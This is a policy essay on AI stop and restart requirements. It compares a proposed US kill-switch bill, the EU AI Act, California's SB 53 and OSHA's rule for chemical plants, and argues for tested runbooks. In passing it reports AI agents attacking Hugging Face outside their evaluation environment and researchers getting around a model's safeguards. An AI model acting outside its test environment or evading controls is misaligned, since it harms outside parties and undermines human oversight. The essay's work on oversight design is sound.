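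A second gap is that an event does not count as a covered incident if it happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and should not have to fear a government order each time they succeed. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the evaluation's environment was no longer controlled. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still cover the attack.

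*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the incident. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the poor fit. The drafters could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

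California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they had a way to shut it down completely. The bill defined a full shutdown to include stopping training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### How the US suspended Claude Fable 5

A government can already interrupt access to a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

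The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Later that month, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic made the models available again. Roll Call mentions no conditions that Anthropic had to meet first.

Lieu's office says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The order was narrower, but it led to a complete suspension because the company could not carry out a partial one. A runbook should therefore include partial stops that engineers have tested, such as stops by region, customer or tool. The export controls concerned who could use finished models, so they are a poor precedent for halting a model in training that is doing damage on its own.

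### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a stop button. Developers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that human overseers can interrupt them and bring them to a stop in a safe state. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act generally does not apply to systems still in development.

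Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the code does cover training. Each developer largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must write them down in advance.

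California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents and manage risks from using their models internally. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, but it penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a commitment in the framework can become a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, takes a similar approach.

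The table compares these laws with the federal bill and with a rule for chemical plants.

| Rule | Must there be a way to stop? | Does it deal with restarting? | Does it cover the development stage? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | No | Generally not | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable models, with the code of practice | Not specifically | Only through the general rule that risks must be acceptable | Yes | The same |
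| California SB 53 | No | No | Partly, through internal use | $1 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | No | Unclear | $20 million a day |
| US process-safety rule for chemical plants | Yes, with a written procedure | Yes, with a written procedure | Yes, including a plant's first start-up | $165,514 per wilful or repeated violation (2025) |

California's maximum penalty is about what it costs to leave 16,000 chips idle for 25 hours. A developer that broke its own framework to restart a cluster of that size two days early would save more than the penalty, if the state counted a single violation and nothing went wrong. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

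### The rule for chemical plants

Of the rules in the table, only the one for chemical plants requires written procedures for both stopping and restarting. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has applied it since 1992 to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each plant's procedures must cover every phase of operation, including emergency shutdown and the start-up that follows.

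The shutdown procedure must state the conditions that require a shutdown and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The procedures must also give the consequences of exceeding the plant's operating limits and the steps for correcting or avoiding that. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate, and audit compliance at least every three years. The same rule requires pre-startup reviews.

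OSHA does not prescribe the steps themselves. An inspector is unlikely to know the right filling level for a particular tower, but can easily find out whether the plant has set one and whether the operators know it. The same approach would suit AI training. A regulator does not understand a developer's scheduler, but it can check that the runbook lists the signs that require a stop, the person responsible and the conditions for a restart.

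A certificate can be false. The Texas City refinery was subject to this rule, and its operators still overfilled the tower. OSHA fined BP $21 million after the explosion and proposed another $87 million in 2009, mostly because BP had not corrected the problems it had agreed to fix.

A regulator could ask for a cluster's drill results, which are harder to fake. It could also require developers to certify the stop procedure after each significant software change, with a full outside check once a year.

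### Rules that go out of date

The usual argument against binding rules is that AI changes too quickly for them. In its policy, Anthropic calls it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models will need. The policy's revision history supports this argument, since Anthropic updated version 3.0 four times in the 19 weeks after publishing it, which is faster than any legislature can work.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each revision on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but not to change a policy that does not work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic board member similarly defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

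A team whose run is on hold can expect to want the wrong thing, like the sailor who ties himself to the mast. This is a fair argument for binding some decisions in advance, but it does not justify fixing the details. A law could require a tested stop, a hold that the run's team cannot release, and written restart conditions, while letting each company choose the commands and update them as often as it liked. Companies should not be free to change the restart conditions during a hold, because anyone who wanted to restart the run could then weaken them.

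Runbooks also avoid part of the problem that Anthropic had with its thresholds. Determining whether a model could help build a biological weapon is a hard scientific problem, but engineers can look up whether a sandbox sent packets to an outside address.

### Promises that create liability

Company lawyers worry that a specific public promise gives regulators, investors and victims grounds to sue. A company that promises to stop within 30 minutes and takes 40 has broken its word, but it probably would not have if it had promised to respond "promptly". SB 53 strengthens the incentive to write a modest framework, because it penalizes companies that don't follow their own.

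Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It says it does this to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. Whatever the motive, keeping a more ambitious promise out of the legally enforced document leaves it less exposed to legal penalties.

Vagueness also has legal risks, because a company with no written stop procedure may find it hard to show after an accident that it took reasonable care. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving its detailed runbook and drill results to a regulator in confidence and publishing only a summary. The Kill Switch Act would make this easier by exempting non-public information in company submissions from freedom-of-information requests. The public would then depend on the regulator to review the full documents.

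Lawmakers can also remove any legal advantage of vague runbooks by setting a minimum level of detail for every developer. Under OSHA's rule, for example, a chemical plant's procedure must state which conditions require a shutdown and who must carry it out, so a procedure that only tells operators to "shut down when appropriate" does not comply.
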